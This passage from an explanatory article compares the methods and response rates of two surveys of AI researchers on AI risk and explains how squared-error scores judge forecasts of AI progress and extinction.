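Grace also criticizes the UCL survey's methods, in particular its response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues give their rate as 7.6%. Both figures for the UCL survey are correct, but they count different things. The team sent 99,516 invitations, and 7,595 people (7.6%) started the survey. Only 5,318 (5.3%) completed it, 4,260 (4.3%) were included in the final dataset, and 3,718 (3.7%) answered the worry question.

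ESPAI's 15% also counts everyone who answered anything, so the matching UCL figure is the 7.6%. 14% of the people ESPAI contacted reached the last question, compared with the 5.3% who completed the UCL survey. ESPAI's response rate was therefore two to three times as high on either count. ESPAI offered respondents $50 and sent many reminders, while the UCL team paid nothing and sent two.

A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. An unpaid survey about AI might attract researchers who are tired of hearing about extinction or, equally, those who are worried about it. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely, but the UCL paper has no data that would show which group was more likely to reply. Grace's team compared respondents with non-respondents and found, for example, that people who had taken their first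 degree in Asia replied less often than average. The members of this group who did reply gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so the group's under-representation probably lowered ESPAI's figures.

Another of Grace's complaints is that the UCL team left out 20% of the completed surveys, and 1,058 of the 5,318 are indeed missing from the dataset. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. That explains the gap only if a fifth of those who finished had not clicked "yes", which seems a lot. Grace also called the choice of people to survey opaque. The team's 2026 paper, which came out after that criticism, explains the choice, including the subject categories on the preprint server.

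Neither survey reached everyone who might count as an expert. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that ESPAI left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. People who publish there might worry more about discrimination and less about extinction. The UCL team's preprints included work by social scientists, which could be another reason existential risk ranked low.

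The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Grace acknowledges that AI researchers commonly seem to express more concern about problems other than extinction, which is the UCL survey's main finding. Grace also concedes that respondents who gave 5% to "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment.

### Scoring forecasts

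One advantage of forecasts over worries is that events can show how good a forecast was. A common method is to count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, then square the difference between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. If a major AI harm event occurs by 2050, the experts' 62% will score (1 − 0.62)² = 0.14 and the public's 35% will score (1 − 0.35)² = 0.42. If none occurs, the experts will score 0.38 and the public 0.12. A researcher's worry about misinformation cannot be scored this way. Even if little harm follows, the worry may have been sensible and may have prompted somebody to prevent the harm.

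The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 2022 tournament's forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

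The experts predicted AI progress slightly better, but this is weak evidence for their more pessimistic view of AI risk. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the best forecasters did not share any particular view of existential risk. Predicting the result of a mathematics contest may also require different knowledge from predicting an existential catastrophe.

Scores are also of very little use for judging forecasts of a single unlikely event. If humanity survives the century, a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance will score 0.0001 and one who gave it 5% will score 0.0025, but survival won't have proved either of them wrong. The institute expects its next set of answers in 2030, when it can check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years give extinction a different probability than the rest do.
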